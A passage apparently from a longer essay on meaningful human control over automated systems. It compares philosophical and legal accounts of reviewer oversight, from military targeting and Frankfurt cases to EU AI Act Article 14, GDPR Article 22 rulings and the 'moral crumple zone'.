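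Wood also disputes the tracking condition. A thermostat can't detect that a visitor needs a warmer room for medical reasons, yet the person who set it still controls it. Someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun but uses it negligently. Wood is right that misusing something is different from losing control of it, but bystanders care about where the bullets land, which the shooter doesn't control. The two sides are partly talking about control of different things, and the tracking condition is closer to what the public expects when a government promises human control.

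Wood assumes that commanders act in good faith, know the weapon well and don't use systems that keep learning after launch. A company could copy his approach by limiting which folders each agent can reach. But software agents may change with every update, so somebody has to keep checking that the limits still work. Gaube and colleagues treat this as a separate layer of oversight, in which people study results over days or weeks, without a countdown, and then redesign or retrain the system.

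### Software that only recommends

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, argue that the demand for control should also cover decision-support systems, even though a person makes the final decision. A reviewer of such a system is supposed to act as a fail-safe by catching errors that the software can't catch itself, and being present isn't enough to do that.

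Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two reasons why reviewers run out of time. The first is that the situation itself sometimes imposes the limit. A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, and some people hope that AI will detect launches sooner and so give leaders longer to decide. Amoroso and colleagues reply that leaders would also have to check whether the software was right. If the software saved two minutes and checking it took five, leaders would have three minutes less to decide.

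In other cases the organisation creates the shortage itself. Israeli officers told the magazine +972 that automation had raised the number of targets their army could generate from 50 a year to 100 a day. One said, "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". In Sterz and colleagues' terms, this pressure damages the reviewers' intentions as well as their knowledge, because a careful reviewer looks unproductive. The testimony is anonymous, but the incentive would be a problem in any review team.

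Amoroso and colleagues propose that users of such software must be able to assess whether its account of the facts is true, form a considered judgement about its advice, and foresee the likely effects of following it. They recommend interfaces that slow people down when they make high-stakes decisions, clearly assigned responsibilities, and training in where the software fails. The proposal suits decisions about targets on a list, which can usually wait, but helps much less against an incoming missile, when there may be no time to slow down.

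### Applying the accounts to the release rules

The table shows when each account would accept that people are in control. None of them treats a consent rule as sufficient in itself.

| Account | Consent rule | Veto rule | Automatic release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | If the reviewer judges each attack with accurate information | If a person has judged the attack beforehand and a timely stop is possible | On the same terms as the veto rule |
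| Horowitz and Scharre | If approval is informed and not a reflex | If trained people switch on a tested system and supervise it | On the same terms, as in missile defence |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | If the system responds to the right reasons and one person understands it and answers for it | On the same terms | On the same terms |
| Sterz and colleagues | If the reviewer has knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions | If the reviewer also has time for the veto to work | Only if the reviewer can still prevent or undo the harm |
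| Cummings (certification instead of control) | Approval adds little under heavy time pressure | A veto adds little under heavy time pressure | Acceptable for uses that the system's certification covers |
| Wood | If the reviewer does not simply defer to the software | If informed users set tight limits in advance | On the same terms |
| Amoroso and colleagues | If the reviewer has time to assess the advice and its effects | If the reviewer can do this before the deadline | Requires limits on duration, scope and scale, and a way to intervene |

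The release rule matters most to accounts that focus on the reviewer. For accounts that also include designers and commanders, it is one setting among several. A company could meet Wood's standard by limiting what its agents can reach and still fail Sterz and colleagues' test, because the operator can never veto in time. The company could then truthfully claim human control of the system, but not control by the operator.

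### Frankfurt's bystander

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published a thought experiment about two men, Jones and Black. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and can force him to do it, but would rather not interfere. He waits, and will step in only if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

Frankfurt used the case to argue that Jones is responsible even though he couldn't have done otherwise. Black could have taken over at any moment, but we wouldn't say that the action was Black's. A reviewer who watches the software and never uses their veto is in a similar position. This suggests that a veto doesn't make its holder the author of what the software does, though it may make them answerable for letting it happen.

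The comparison isn't exact, because Black would step in to make sure the action happens, whereas a reviewer steps in to prevent it. A reviewer who could have stopped the action has more to answer for than Black, especially if stopping it was their job, but they are still not its author. Similarly, a lifeguard who ignores someone pushing a swimmer into deep water has let the swimmer drown, but did not push them.

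A bigger difference is that Frankfurt's story has an author, Jones. If software isn't a moral agent, it can't take his place. The author must be whoever chose the threshold and the release rule, or there may be no single author. Sometimes the reviewer also chose the settings, as when a programmer turns on automatic approval for their own project. That choice would make the programmer an author even without a veto.

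People can also act by staying silent. NATO often adopts documents by a "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless a member government objects by a deadline. A government that reads the text, agrees with it and lets the deadline pass has approved it as much as if it had voted. This works because governments know the rule and have time to consider the text. Likewise, a reviewer can approve an item by studying it and deliberately letting the timer run out. A reviewer who never saw the item, or was still reading when time ran out, has not approved it, though the log may look the same in all three cases.

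In another case relevant to late vetoes, Fischer and Ravizza describe a man who sees a child drowning and decides not to bother helping. Unknown to him, sharks in the water would have stopped him from reaching the child. He is to blame for not trying, but not for failing to save the child, since he couldn't have. Likewise, a reviewer who ignores an item with too short a decision window may deserve criticism for not looking, but not for the deleted records.

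Frankfurt's original conclusion applies to a reviewer who approves something that would have gone ahead anyway. Suppose an officer studies a target carefully and approves the strike, not knowing that a commander would have overruled a refusal. The officer's answer made no difference to the outcome, but the officer is still responsible for approving the strike. The causal share can therefore miss this kind of responsibility.

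Philosophers still argue over Frankfurt's cases. A common objection is that Black has to know in advance what Jones will decide. If he has an infallible sign, the story assumes that the decision was already fixed, which is part of the dispute. If the sign is fallible, Jones could still have chosen otherwise. Any real system that forecasts a person's decision has only fallible signs, as the controllers who refused their own solutions showed. The objection doesn't undermine the point about unused vetoes, which doesn't depend on whether Jones could have done otherwise.

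With these qualifications, the reading is sound. Someone who considers using a veto and decides against it can be the author of the resulting action, but merely leaving a veto unused isn't enough. Whether a reviewer is answerable for letting something happen depends on whether they could have recognised it and stopped it in time.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and parts of policing. The Act does not cover purely military systems. A company's office agents wouldn't count as high-risk just because they can delete records.

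Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. The system must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, a term used in the law. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 is unusual for a law in recognising a psychological bias, but Skitka's experiments suggest that awareness alone may not achieve much. The article doesn't set a minimum catch rate or decision window. A regulator could still argue that oversight isn't effective if hardly any vetoes can arrive in time, and Sterz and colleagues' four conditions would be a useful checklist for that argument.

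The article requires a particular release rule only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two people have separately confirmed it. This is a consent rule with two reviewers, though the law allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control. Separate confirmation is important because a second reviewer who has seen the first one's answer may simply agree with it.

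Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws.

### When a score is the decision

European data protection law already has a test for token human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include explicit consent. The word "solely" gives companies a reason to put a person at the end of the process, even if that person changes nothing.

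In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court reasoned that accepting this argument would leave a gap in the law, because the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not count as having decided anything.

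The ruling supports looking beyond the person who gives the final approval. If reviewers almost always follow a model's output, the important decision may have come earlier, when the model produced that output. But the court didn't specify how much reliance counts as "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in nearly all cases. However, a high rate of agreement, like a high approval rate, isn't enough to distinguish careful review from rubber-stamping.

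Under guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, companies can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it.

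In April 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court ruled in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found the staff's involvement hardly more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown that they had any real influence on the outcome. A company that wants to defend its reviews therefore needs records of what reviewers looked at and how often they changed the result.

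Under these tests, a decision about a person that takes effect under a veto rule because a timer ran out would probably count as solely automated. A reviewer could have stopped it, but nobody considered the person's data. The tests cover only decisions about people, so they don't apply to halting an agent or rolling back a company's files.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her 2019 paper, Elish argues that blaming the person similarly protects the system and the company behind it.

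One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised, and stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but relying on automation had also left them unprepared to take over, and they had to do so at the worst moment.

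In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber over the Tempe crash. In 2023, the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Elish's idea fits this case only in part, since the operator could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road. But only the operator was convicted, although Uber also contributed to what went wrong. The idea better fits the Patriot officer who faced a reprimand for not aborting a missile.

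Punishing a reviewer for missing a 2.5-second window won't make the next reviewer faster. This is a problem for the reply to Elish that blame is useful because it gives reviewers a reason to check carefully.

Another reply is that operators often escape blame by pointing to the machine. Amoroso and colleagues cite the concern that an official who overrides an AI system is personally responsible if the override goes wrong, while one who follows the system can blame it. This can happen alongside what Elish describes, although the two seem to conflict. A reviewer may follow the software because it feels safer, and still be blamed after an accident because investigators have a log with the reviewer's name on it.

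A company might also argue that the operator accepted the job knowing the risks. A drunk driver is responsible for an earlier choice, and perhaps the operator is too. This is fair only if the operator knew how little time they would get and was reasonably free to refuse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a philosophical example in which a captain forces a man named Jim to choose one prisoner to die by threatening to kill them all otherwise. The responsibility goes back to the captain, who created the choice. Managers who give a reviewer more cases than anyone could review are in a similar but less extreme position.

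The most difficult reply is that excusing the operator may leave nobody to blame, because the operator couldn't have stopped the harm, the engineers couldn't have foreseen it, and the software can't be guilty of anything. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this the "responsibility gap" in 2004, referring to machines that learn and whose makers can't fully predict or control what they will do.

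*Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) suggests that collective responsibility can help fill the gap. A group that designs, approves and uses a weapon can be responsible together for what it does, but each member may then feel responsible for very little. Sterz and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing several people to be responsible at once, each because of their own power and knowledge. A manager who set an unworkable countdown would be no less responsible because an engineer had also approved it.

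The gap is also smaller in some areas of law than in others. A criminal conviction usually requires knowledge or intention, and in some accidents nobody may have had either. But under strict liability, a company must compensate victims for certain kinds of harm even if it did nothing wrong. Lawmakers could apply this to companies that run pre-staged overrides, so that victims wouldn't have to prove which person was at fault. These companies would then have to pay for harm that their reviewers had too little time to prevent, which would give them a reason to fix the problem before an accident.
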